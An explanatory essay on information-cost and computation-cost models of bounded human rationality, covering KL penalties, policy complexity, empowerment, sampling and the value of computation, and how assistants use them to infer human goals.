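# Information costs and computation costs as models of human limits

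## Why does an assistant need a model of human limits?

Bounded rationality is the study of how people choose when they lack the time, information or mental capacity to find the best option. The standard model of choice assumes that a person picks the option with the highest expected value. Models of bounded rationality add a cost. In an information-cost model, the cost is for information, and it rises as the person's choices move away from a default or depend on finer details of the situation. In a computation-cost model, the cost is for explicit steps of thought, such as samples drawn, plans examined or items held in memory. Psychologists and economists developed both kinds of model to explain human behaviour. Designers of AI assistants now use them too, because an assistant often has to work out what people want from what they do.

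*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) uses a small maze to show why an assistant needs a model of human limits. When the maze holds only a blue star, the walker goes to it. When it also holds an orange star that is easy to find, the walker goes to the orange one, so the walker prefers orange. Then the walls change. The orange star is now harder to find, though the best path to it is no longer than before, and the walker heads for blue. An assistant that saw only this last walk could not tell from the path whether the walker wanted blue or wanted orange and could not find it. If the walker wanted blue, the assistant should stay out of the way. If the walker wanted orange, a hint to turn right at the start would be enough. To decide between these, the assistant has to rely on its assumptions about the walker's limits.

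The most widely used assumption is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. In this model, people err at random and rarely make large errors. Jacob and colleagues object that the probability depends only on the action's true value, not on how hard that value was to discover. Since the two mazes offer the same values, the model predicts the same behaviour in both, and an assistant that relies on it has to attribute the switch to blue to chance or a change of taste.

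Taking a longer route can also be sensible. *Resource-rational decision making* (Bhui, Lai and Gershman, 2021) mentions people who take a longer but simpler way across a city to avoid the risk of getting lost. They may already know that a shorter route exists, in which case guiding them through its turns might help much more than telling them about it.

Getting the limit wrong can be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) had a robot infer the goals of simulated people with various biases, so that they could check its answers against the true reward function. One example takes place on a five-by-five grid of slippery ice, with a reward at the top and another at the bottom. A walker who plans no more than four steps ahead goes to the bottom, because the top reward lies beyond that horizon. A robot that assumes the walker is Boltzmann-rational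 concludes that the bottom reward is worth nearly as much as the top one, or more. In some of the simulations, this kind of mistake left the robot worse off than if it had kept its initial beliefs.

With the right model of the bias, though, the robot often learned more from a biased walker than from a perfect planner. On the same kind of grid, a perfect planner takes the long way round a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 1 or nothing. A walker who looks only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1 and passes it by if it is worth nothing. A robot that knows how far ahead the walker looks can therefore tell from the path whether the walker values the nearer reward, which it couldn't tell from the perfect planner's path.

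An assistant especially needs a model of human limits when it has to infer someone's goal from a failed plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) starts from the finding that 18-month-old infants offer help to adults whose plans have just failed. In one of the paper's puzzles, a player wants a blue gem behind locked doors and uses the first key to get closer to it, without realising that reaching it takes two more keys from elsewhere, and so never gets the gem. Methods that assume the goal was achievable from wherever the player ended up cannot explain this behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead assume that the player examines a limited number of future states, acts on a partial plan and then plans again. Their program identifies the blue gem as the goal even though the attempt fails.

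An assistant's model of a person can be useful even when it is inaccurate. Chan and colleagues found that, in many cases, a robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann errors. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that small biases can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. The first result relies on adversarially constructed biases, so the second is probably the better guide to ordinary users, as far as its assumptions hold for them.

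The assumed limit also determines which options the assistant thinks the person has. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon distinguished the alternatives open to a person from the smaller set that the person "considers". A robot that is wrong about what the person could have chosen can badly misjudge the person's goal. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a most extreme case in which the person's choice looks like the worst possible one for their real goal, so the robot updates towards the opposite goal. In the maze, an assistant that counts every star with an open path to it will conclude that the walker has two possible destinations. If it assumes a short search, it will count only one, and a hint can then add a destination without any change to the maze.

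An assistant needs a model of human limits even if it doesn't try to guess the person's goals. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) discusses assistants that try to increase a person's influence over the future, whatever the person wants to do with it. Their measure of influence depends on how the person actually behaves, so they need a good model of the person's limits.

### The quantities

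A **policy** is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a commuter's policy might be to walk with probability 0.75 and catch the bus with probability 0.25 on dry days, and to always catch the bus when it rains.

**Utility** is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person. If walking on a dry day is worth 10 to the commuter and taking the bus is worth 6, the policy's average utility on dry days is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. Always walking on those days would give 10.

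**Entropy** measures uncertainty about an outcome. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

and the unit is the bit. Eight equally likely options have an entropy of 3 bits, because three successive halvings take eight down to one. A fair coin has 1 bit. The commuter's choice on a dry day has 0.81 bits, a little less than the coin, since "walk" is the better guess. Some authors use natural logarithms and count in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats.

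**KL divergence** measures how far one set of probabilities, P, lies from another, Q. It is the average log-ratio between the two, with the average taken under P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q).

In information-cost models, Q is usually the default policy, the probabilities with which a person would choose each action without deliberating, and P is the policy they adopt after some thought. Suppose someone faces eight doors and would by default pick one at random. Choosing the third door every time takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If they already choose the third door half the time out of habit, choosing it every time takes only 1 bit. If the default policy gives a door zero probability, no finite number of bits is enough for them to choose it.

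**Mutual information** measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another. It equals the entropy of the second variable minus the entropy that remains once the first is known. Suppose wet and dry days are equally common. If a commuter always walks when it is dry and always takes the bus when it is wet, the mutual information between weather and transport is 1 bit, because the weather determines the choice. If the commuter takes the bus every day, it is 0 bits. For the commuter with the 0.75 habit, it is 0.55 bits. When the two variables are situations and actions, as they are here, mutual information is called policy complexity, and some information-cost models use it as the information cost of a policy.

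**Empowerment** is also a mutual information, this time between a person's actions and later states of the world, using the action probabilities that maximize it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, credit the idea to Klyubin and colleagues in 2005 and introduce it with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. Empowerment measures what a person could do to the world, whether or not they do it. When the outcome of every action is certain, it equals the logarithm of the number of reachable states. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) explains that choosing one sequence of actions for each reachable state, and making those sequences equally likely, maximizes the entropy of the resulting state. For example, eight doors into eight different rooms give 3 bits. If five of the doors open into the same room, only four rooms are reachable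 and empowerment falls to 2 bits.

Because this definition says "as large as possible", empowerment can be much higher than the mutual information for an agent that acts at random. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. An agent that picks at random almost never uses the last action, so the mutual information between its actions and the outcome is about 0.08 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the best choice of probabilities reaches each state half the time.

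*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) states explicitly that this best policy is used to score a state and does not predict what the human will do. A person who has no idea which of the 100 buttons matters has the same empowerment as one who knows. **Effective empowerment** is the same mutual information under the person's actual policy, so it would be 0.08 bits for someone who presses buttons at random. Human limits affect that policy, so an assistant needs a model that predicts it to calculate effective empowerment in a new situation.

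### Two lineages and one ambiguous label

Both families of models derive from Simon's work. He wanted a theory of choice to fit "the access to information and the computational capacities" that organisms actually have. The term "bounded rationality" came later, in his 1957 book *Models of Man*, according to the journal Competition Policy International. Later researchers tended to focus on either limited information or limited computation.

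*Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models limits on information as a communication channel of finite capacity between what people observe and how they act. A person in this model can have all the facts in front of them and still respond to only a limited amount of that information. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) uses the mathematics of free energy from physics to model a decision-maker who trades expected utility against the KL divergence from their prior behaviour. The Boltzmann model is the special case in which that prior is uniform.

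Simon's paper gives an early example of limits on computation. Sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for clearly won positions and checking only the replies that might spoil them, Simon reduced these to fewer than 100 lines in each of two test positions. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), treated deciding what to think about as a problem in its own right. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes their central quantity, the value of computation, as the expected improvement in the decision from further thought minus the cost of that thought. When no computation has positive value, the agent stops thinking and acts. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned this tradition into a method for psychology. The researcher posits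 a set of mental operations and their costs, derives the best strategy those operations allow, and tests it against human data.

Research on assistants uses both information costs and computation costs. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) models the user's responses with a KL penalty. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models a user whose memory decays, and its assistant infers the user's memory limit from their behaviour in a simple maze.

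The names in the literature do not follow this division. Bhui and colleagues apply "resource-rational" to models whose costs are mutual information, and treat "computationally rational" as a synonym. Lieder and Griffiths count Sims's rational inattention as a form of resource rationality. Ortega and Braun call their entropy term a "computational cost", although their model does not count steps of computation. A reader therefore has to check a model's equation to see which kind of cost it uses.

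It is clearer to name a model by what it penalizes. An information-cost model penalizes an entropy, a divergence or a mutual information. This includes the models Bhui and colleagues review under the title *Resource-rational decision making*. A computation-cost model penalizes the use of samples, node expansions (future states examined during a search), comparisons or memory items. The term "resource-rational" is best kept for computation-cost models.

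## What does a person do if thinking costs information?

In an information-cost model, a person with the default policy Q chooses the policy P that maximizes

F(P) = Σ P(a)U(a) − (1/β) D(P‖Q).

The first term is the average utility of the person's actions. The second subtracts 1/β units of utility for each nat of KL divergence from the default (the logarithms are natural). When the inverse temperature β is high, each nat subtracts little utility. Ortega, Braun and colleagues call F the free energy in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015).

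To find the best policy, imagine moving a little probability from one action to another. The average utility changes by the difference between the two utilities, and the divergence changes by the difference between the two log-ratios, log(P(a)/Q(a)). At the best policy no such move can help, so the quantity

U(a) − (1/β) log(P(a)/Q(a))

has the same value for every action. Solving for P gives

P(a) = Q(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z,

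where Z = Σ Q(a) exp(βU(a)) makes the probabilities add up to one. The person in effect multiplies the default probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with its utility.

Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0 to someone whose default probabilities for them are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the worst option is the most likely by habit. At β = 1 the factors are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Multiplying each default probability by its factor gives weights of 0.74, 0.82 and 0.60, and dividing each weight by their sum, 2.15, gives the choice probabilities.

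| Policy | Best option | Middle option | Worst option | Average utility | Information (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimal at β = 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Optimal at β = 3 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 1.85 | 1.69 |
| Always the best option | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, always choosing the best option would yield 2 but have an information cost of 2.30, which is worse than not thinking. The optimal policy yields about 0.77 after subtracting the information cost, compared with 0.50 for the default. At β = 3, the cost per nat is a third as large, and the person chooses the best option 86% of the time. The person's choices approach the default as β falls towards zero, and approach always choosing the best option as β grows without limit.

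The same formula describes a person who has a fixed capacity for information instead of a fixed cost per unit of it. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (Gottwald and Braun, 2018) starts from an upper limit on the average divergence, and β takes whatever value keeps the person within that limit. The two assumptions are indistinguishable in a single task, but they predict different behavior when the stakes change. If every utility in the example doubles, a person with a fixed information cost behaves as if β had doubled, and chooses the best option 66% of the time instead of 34%. A person with a fixed capacity of 0.30 nats chooses each option as often as before.

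### Three versions of the cost

In the simplest version, the default is uniform over N actions. The divergence then equals log N − H(P), so the cost rises with every nat by which the person's choices are more predictable than a random pick. The solution is the Boltzmann model, in which the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their utilities. With the utilities above and β = 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

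The second version keeps the KL penalty with a default that is fixed but not uniform. The odds between two actions are the default odds multiplied by exp(β × the difference in utility). In the example, the default favors the middle option over the best one by three to one. A utility difference of 1 multiplies the best option's odds by 2.72, which doesn't quite offset this habit, so the person chooses the middle option slightly more often than the best one. An assistant that assumed the Boltzmann model would conclude that they preferred the middle option.

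Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, point out that Cicero, an AI system that outperformed international players at the strategy game Diplomacy, used a closely related KL penalty. A person's default, however, is hard to observe. Given any utilities and any nonzero choice probabilities in a single situation, some default will make the formula fit exactly. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that, for any policy, one can construct an objective it optimizes. To test a model with a fixed default, a researcher has to measure the default separately or hold it constant while the utilities change.

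The third version removes this freedom by letting the person choose the default as well. If the person uses one default across many situations, the average divergence is the mutual information between situations and actions plus the divergence of the person's average behaviour from the default. The second term is zero only when the default equals the average behaviour, so that default minimises the average divergence and leaves only the mutual information, or policy complexity. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* gives a reason to treat policy complexity as a cognitive cost, noting that mutual information is the smallest average number of bits that can carry a signal through a noisy channel without error.

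This version has no general closed-form solution, because the policy and the default depend on each other. The Blahut–Arimoto iteration solves it by computing the best policy for the current default, setting the default to the average behaviour under that policy, and repeating until neither changes.

For example, a commuter chooses each day between walking and taking the bus, and three days in four are dry. Walking is worth 1 on a dry day, the bus is worth 1 on a wet day, and the wrong choice is worth 0. With β = 2 and a default that gives walking and the bus equal probability, the commuter makes the right choice 88% of the time in either weather, and so walks on 69% of all days. If the default probability of walking is then reset to 69%, they walk on 77% of days. Resetting the default again raises this to 80%, and with further rounds it settles at 83%.

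By then the commuter wrongly takes the bus on only 3% of dry days but wrongly walks on 39% of wet ones, although both mistakes are equally bad. The Boltzmann model with the same β predicts a 12% error rate in both kinds of weather. Both models predict the right choice on 88% of days overall, so we could tell them apart from a record of which mistakes the commuter makes, but not from a record of how often they choose well.

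The bias towards walking arises because the information needed to choose an action depends on how far its probability rises above its average. The commuter usually walks, so choosing to walk on a particular day takes little information, while reliably choosing the rarely used bus when it rains takes a lot. With this bias, the commuter uses 0.20 nats a day, compared with 0.33 for someone who reaches the same overall accuracy from a uniform default. If information use is penalised heavily enough, as at β = 1, the best policy is to walk every day, whatever the weather. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* uses the same formula to model people's choices in behavioural experiments.

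Matějka and McKay derive this formula differently in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. Their decision-maker does not know what the options are worth but can investigate before choosing, and is free to choose what to ask. The cost is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions needed. In the resulting formula, the probability of choosing each option before any investigation replaces the default. If nothing distinguishes the options in advance, these probabilities are equal and the Boltzmann model follows. The Boltzmann model is therefore a more natural assumption for a newcomer than for someone with years of practice.

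Matějka and McKay also show that a mutual-information cost avoids an old objection to the Boltzmann model. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half the time. A blue bus then appears that is identical to the red one except for its colour. The Boltzmann model predicts that the traveller will take each of the three a third of the time, because it gives every option the same default probability. With a mutual-information cost, the traveller treats the two buses as one option and still takes the train half the time. A fixed default that isn't uniform can give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues prove that dividing an option into sub-options changes nothing as long as their default probabilities add up to the original option's, so the traveller needs a default of one half for the train and one quarter for each bus.

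Some predictions require the mutual-information version. In one of Matějka and McKay's examples, a safe option pays 1/2, and a risky one pays 0 in a likely state of the world and 1 in an unlikely state. If the unlikely state is improbable enough, the person takes the safe option without checking which state has occurred. Checking becomes worthwhile when a third option is added that pays a large sum in the likely state and loses the same sum in the unlikely one. If the person then discovers that the unlikely state has occurred, they take the risky option they previously ignored. In the Boltzmann model, and in the version with a fixed default, adding an option can only make the existing ones less likely to be chosen. An assistant that used either model would not predict that suggesting a new option could make an old one more popular.

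### Why a logarithm?

All three versions measure cost with logarithms of probabilities. Ortega and colleagues argue that this form follows from three requirements. They describe deliberation as a search in which a person draws options at random from a reference set until one falls inside a smaller target set. The cost of the search should

- depend only on the probability p that a draw hits the target, and vary continuously with it;
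- add up, so that narrowing the set in two stages costs as much as doing it in one;
- rise as p falls.

When a search has two stages, their probabilities multiply and their costs add. The cost function f must therefore satisfy

f(pq) = f(p) + f(q),

and the only continuous functions that do so and rise as p falls have the form −(1/β) log p. For example, finding one door among eight can begin by narrowing the eight to four. The probabilities of the two stages are 1/2 and 1/4, and log 2 + log 4 = log 8. The expected number of draws does not add up in this way, since the stages take 2 and 4 draws while the whole search takes 8. These requirements therefore rule out the number of draws as the cost and allow its logarithm.

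Ortega and colleagues move from sets to policies by treating the default as the reference and the final policy as the target. The cost of changing the default into the final policy is then the average cost of the individual actions plus a KL divergence. They define an action's utility as its negative cost, up to a constant, which gives the free energy.

Utility here means whatever accounts for the change from the default to the final policy. So if a researcher measures utility independently, in money or minutes saved, the argument does not guarantee that people will trade it against log-ratios. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) had tied utility to probability even more directly, by placing similar requirements on gains in utility and deriving a logarithmic relation between the two.

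A physical argument also leads to the logarithm. Ortega and Braun consider a gas molecule in a box. Pushing it into a fraction p of the volume takes work proportional to −log p. A coin, a door or a train facing north or south can also store one bit, and Ortega and Braun assume that the same law holds for each, with its own exchange rate between bits and energy. On this view, β is the rate for a particular decision-maker. The argument makes the logarithm plausible for any physical system that processes information, but it does not show that the effort people try to save is proportional to this work.

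Additivity is probably the most questionable of the three requirements, because the cost of a decision can depend on how a person makes it. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty*, compare checking a list item by item with repeatedly halving a sorted list, which takes far fewer steps. They drop additivity and require only that the cost rise whenever uncertainty falls, for instance when probability moves from a less likely option to a more likely one. Many functions meet this condition, including the f-divergences, a large family that contains KL.

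Another member of the family is the Pearson chi-squared divergence, Σ (P − Q)²/Q. Under this measure, picking one of eight equally likely doors in a single step costs 7. Halving the options three times costs 1 each time, for a total of 3. KL gives log 8 either way. Gottwald and Braun prove that splitting a decision into stages never raises the cost under any f-divergence. They suggest that KL may describe the part of the cost that no cleverer strategy can remove. If so, people who think inefficiently will have higher costs than KL predicts.

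The choice of divergence also affects behaviour. With a fixed default and a chi-squared cost, the ratio of an action's final probability to its default probability rises linearly with utility, not exponentially. Bad options can then have zero probability, which never happens with KL at a finite β. In the three-option example, the worst option's probability falls to zero once β reaches 4.

Ortega, who was first author on the 2015 argument, now treats KL as one case among several. In *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026), Ortega simulated three decision-makers on the same task, each with a different cost from the same family (KL, chi-squared and squared Hellinger). By changing the scale of the losses and slightly altering individual losses, Ortega could recover from each decision-maker's choices how it traded loss against information. The three requirements are a good reason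 to try the logarithm first, and similar experiments with people could test it directly, though people may not follow a formula exactly as the simulated decision-makers do.

### New actions and similar actions

A commuter whose default leaves out a new tram line will never take it, however fast it is, because choosing an action with zero default probability would require infinite information. The mutual-information version avoids this only if the commuter works out a new default with the tram included, because Blahut–Arimoto iteration never raises a probability that starts at zero. A modeller can give the tram a small default probability, but the prediction then depends heavily on how small it is. Always taking the tram requires 6.9 nats of information if its default probability is one in a thousand and 13.8 if it is one in a million.

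KL also doesn't depend on how similar actions are. For someone who usually contributes 20 tokens to a common fund, switching to 21 takes as much information as switching to 40 if the default gives those two amounts the same probability.

*Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (Evans, Ardon and Ganesh, 2025) proposes a cost that addresses both problems, the Wasserstein distance between the default and the final policy. It measures the work needed to rearrange the default's probabilities into those of the final policy, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. If the three options in the earlier example stand in a row one step apart, always choosing the best one means moving 0.3 by one step and 0.6 by two, for a cost of 1.5. The cost stays finite even when the default gives an action zero probability.

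Evans and colleagues illustrate the idea with data from an earlier experiment in which groups of four people played 20 rounds of a game. In each round, a player received 40 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a player got back only 0.4 for each token contributed and would earn most by contributing nothing. Contributions drifted downwards, but the vast majority of changes from one round to the next were smaller than 5 tokens, and small increases were roughly as common as small decreases. The drift towards zero does not explain why players seem to have stayed close to their previous contributions.

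The researchers then measured how far each player's policy was from three possible defaults: a uniform policy, the player's own policy up to the previous round, and a policy of always contributing nothing. Entropy was the same for all three because it doesn't depend on the default. KL was generally infinite for the last two. When the researchers replaced the zeros with small probabilities, KL became finite but rose very steeply in the early rounds. The Wasserstein distance had none of these problems with any of the defaults.

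These results compare measures of distance and do not test which cost best predicts the players' next choices. The infinities arise partly because Evans and colleagues used the record of a player's past contributions as the estimate of that player's policy, so any amount the player had not yet tried had a default probability of zero.

A Wasserstein penalty also predicts a different kind of behaviour. All the probability of each default action moves to the single action with the highest value minus the penalty for its distance from that default action. Song, He and colleagues (2023) derived this exact solution in *Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods* for machine-learning systems, where a similar penalty limits how much a policy changes in one training step. In the three-option example, each step towards the best option gains 1. If the penalty per step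 is less than 1, the person always chooses the best option, and if it is more than 1, they stay with the default.

The same thing happens in the token game. A player who cares only about their earnings in the current round gains 0.6 for each token they keep instead of contributing. If the price per token of change is below 0.6, the player cuts their contribution straight to zero, and if it is above 0.6, they don't change it. Neither matches the small changes that motivated the proposal. Evans and colleagues also allow a cost that grows with the square of the distance, which produces small steps. At a price of 0.1, for example, the player lowers their contribution by 3 tokens a round until it reaches zero. But this player never raises their contribution, while the real players often did.

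Adding an entropy term to the Wasserstein distance brings back gradual, random choice. Song and colleagues solve this version too, under the name Sinkhorn divergence. If the person has one usual action a₀, the solution is

P(a) ∝ exp(bU(a) − k·d(a, a₀)),

where d is the distance between two actions and b and k are constants. A KL penalty gives exactly the same probabilities if its inverse temperature is b and its default is proportional to exp(−k·d(a, a₀)), that is, if the default is highest at the usual action and falls off with distance from it. Such a default gives every action some probability and favours small changes over large ones. For a person with one usual action, a modeller can therefore deal with both new and similar actions by choosing a better default, without giving up the KL penalty.

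## What does a person do if thinking costs computation?

Two shoppers who always buy the cheapest of eight jars have the same policy, so if they also share a default, their information costs are equal. Their computation costs can still differ. One may compare the price labels in turn, which takes seven comparisons, while the other reads the top line of a sorted price list, which takes none.

Lieder and Griffiths therefore write the objective as a choice among mental procedures. Of all the procedures h that a person's brain can carry out, the best one maximizes

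E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of h].

The cost of thinking is an opportunity cost. It depends on how long the procedure runs, which mental resources it occupies, and what those resources would be worth elsewhere. Because people never know their environment completely, Lieder and Griffiths also give a version of their model that takes the procedure's expected benefit minus its cost and averages it over all the environments consistent with a person's experience.

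### When is another thought worth having?

A person can also build a procedure one step at a time, deciding after each thought whether to have another. Researchers model this as a meta-level decision process. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) explains that its states are states of knowledge, not of the world, and its actions are computations, not movements. In the version that Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) set out in *Selecting Computations*, each computation costs c, and one further action is to stop. Stopping pays the expected utility of whichever option looks best at that point. A way of thinking that takes N computations is then worth

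E[utility of the best-looking option at the end − cN].

Suppose someone's usual café serves a good meal half the time. A new café's rate of good meals is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A good meal is worth 1 and a bad one 0. The person can recall friends' reports of the new café one at a time, at a cost of 0.01 each. After s good reports and f bad ones, the estimated rate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), so it starts at 1/2. One good report would raise it to 2/3, while one bad report would lower it to 1/3 and the person would choose the usual café. Recalling one report therefore raises the expected value of the meal from 0.50 to about 0.58, so the value of that computation is about 0.07 after subtracting its cost.

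Now suppose the first report is good. A bad second report would only bring the estimate back to 1/2, so one more report can't give the person a reason to switch. Someone who looks only one report ahead will therefore stop here. But two more bad reports would lower the estimate to 0.4. Recalling a second report, and a third if the second is bad, raises the expected value by 0.017 and costs 0.013 on average, so the person should continue.

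Hay and colleagues call the rule that looks one thought ahead myopic. They point out that it tends to stop too early, because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. They also prove that it never continues when the best policy would stop. For the café problem, they prove an upper limit of 1/(4c) − 3 computations, which is 22 reports here. The exact value of computation depends on everything the person might think afterwards. It is generally intractable, according to *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), and researchers often use the myopic value instead.

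Hay and colleagues show that a person following the best policy sometimes puts more computation into a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose the new café is good either one third or two thirds of the time. If the reports keep splitting evenly, the person is exactly as uncertain as at the start. They can't recover the effort they have already made, so they have the same reason to continue as before. The probability of such a deliberation falls exponentially with its length, but an observer who saw a long one could easily mistake it for irrational indecision.

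Adding an option can also change what a person thinks about. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, a risky option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and a safer one 0.25 or 1.75. Finding out the value of either costs 0.2. The person already knows the value of a third option. If it is worth 0, they should examine the risky option first, because the safer one would still look best even at 0.25. If the third option is worth 1, they should examine the safer one first, because they would now choose something else if it turned out to be worth 0.25. An assistant that suggests a solid but unexciting alternative may therefore change which of the other two options the person examines first.

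### Paying for samples

The simplest cost is a price per sample. Suppose a person draws options at random, each with a utility anywhere from 0 to 1, and takes the best. The best of n options is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so going from n options to n + 1 adds

1/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

If each sample costs 0.01, the person stops after 9, because the ninth adds 0.011 and the tenth would add only 0.009. If every utility doubles while the cost per sample stays the same, they stop after 13.

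| Samples | Average utility of the best | Total cost | Net value | Net value with doubled utilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 1.56 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.71 |
| 13 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 1.73 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 1.71 |

The best number of samples grows roughly with the square root of the stakes, so the stakes must quadruple to raise it to 19. The net value also changes little near its peak. Someone who draws 13 samples when 9 would be best loses only about 0.01, so they have little reason to learn the exact optimum.

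This person fixes the number of samples in advance, but they can do better by deciding after each sample whether to take another. If the best option so far is worth b, one more sample adds (1 − b)²/2 on average, which falls below 0.01 once b exceeds 0.86. So they should take the first option worth more than 0.86. On average, this takes about 7 samples and raises the net value from 0.81 to 0.86. Simon called this satisficing, which means choosing the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths cite work by Caplin and colleagues showing that satisficing is the best strategy for some problems in which information is costly.

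A sample can also be a guess about the state of the world. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might imagine possible traffic conditions, each as often as it is likely given the evidence, and take the route that is better in most of them. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked in *One and Done?* how many cases such a person should imagine.

If the evidence gives the tunnel a 70% chance of being faster, a perfect reasoner always takes it and is right 70% of the time. A driver who imagines one case takes the tunnel 70% of the time and is right 58% of the time. A driver who imagines three cases is right 61% of the time. Averaged over all possible strengths of evidence, the driver is right 50% of the time with no imagined cases, 67% with one, 70% with three and 75% with perfect reasoning, so the first case brings two thirds of the possible improvement.

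Samples take time that the person could spend on other decisions. Suppose a sample takes one second, an action takes five, a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. In four minutes, someone who takes one sample per decision makes 40 decisions and earns 13.3 points on average, while someone who takes three makes 30 decisions and earns 12. Vul and colleagues found that, with these payoffs, one sample is best whenever an action takes less than about ten times as long as a sample. If wrong answers lose no points, guessing without taking any samples can be best. When actions and samples each take one second, a person who guesses can make 100 decisions in 100 seconds and get 50 right, while a person who takes one sample each time makes only 50 decisions and could at best match that.

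Vul and colleagues' result assumes that samples are independent, come from exactly the right distribution and take only time, and that all strengths of evidence are equally likely. If sampling also took effort, even fewer samples would be best. If most decisions were about as hard as the 70% case, taking more samples would be worthwhile. A real mind may also need many steps to produce one good sample, so a decision based on one sample isn't necessarily quick. Vul and colleagues consider a ratio near ten reasonable for laboratory tasks, because a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds, but they call this speculation. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the stopping rule, since people who stop as soon as one answer is far enough ahead use about as few samples.

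Some human data fit the idea. In one experiment that Vul and colleagues discuss, people were told that a cake had already been in the oven for 45 minutes and estimated its total baking time. The median answer was close to the best possible estimate, but individual answers varied about as much as real baking times do, as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes. Vul and colleagues also compared 25 studies in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur. People chose the likelier outcome more consistently when more money depended on it, and the correlation between the stakes and the estimated number of samples was 0.61. This supports the prediction that people think more when it matters more, but it is weak evidence for sampling in particular. The researchers inferred the number of samples from how consistent the choices were, and a person with a fixed price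 per nat of information also chooses more consistently when the stakes rise.

If people reuse samples, sampling predicts that their errors on separate decisions will be related. A driver who has imagined one traffic jam may base several decisions on it, and all of them will be wrong if the jam isn't there. In the Boltzmann model, errors on separate decisions are usually independent. Vul and colleagues cite evidence that two guesses by the same person become less alike as more time passes between them, and are less alike in people with smaller working memories. Both findings suggest that people remember and reuse their samples.

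Taking few samples is dangerous when a rare outcome is terrible. In Russian roulette, someone who imagines a single spin of the cylinder will picture an empty chamber five times out of six. Vul and colleagues suggest that people might avoid this danger by imagining extreme outcomes more often than they occur. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops that idea, proposing that people's tendency to overweight memorable extremes may be a rational use of limited time. If so, a person may not believe the probabilities they seem to act on.

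### Paying for search and memory

In planning, the steps counted as computation are usually node expansions. Suppose a traveller knows that route A takes 20 minutes, route B takes between 25 and 40, and route C is equally likely to take any time from 10 to 40 minutes. Working out B has no benefit, however uncertain B is, because it cannot change the choice. Working out C has a one-in-three chance of revealing a faster route, which would save 5 minutes on average, so it is worth up to 1 minute 40 seconds of thought.

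The order of search matters as much as its length. With three choices at every junction, examining every possibility four junctions ahead means looking at 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 positions. Five junctions ahead takes 363, so even a person who doubles their computation cannot search one junction further in every direction. They could instead follow a few promising lines much further. Game-playing programs traditionally searched in a fixed order to a limited depth. Hay and colleagues point out that, for the same effort, a program chooses better moves if it concentrates on lines that could change its decision.

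The moves worth thinking about can include ones that look bad. Imagining a blunder takes no more computation than imagining a good move, whereas playing one could lose the game. Hay and colleagues found that a standard search method neglected such moves because its designers had borrowed it from problems in which every trial is an action with real consequences. Their own rules, based on the value of computation, performed better at the board game Go.

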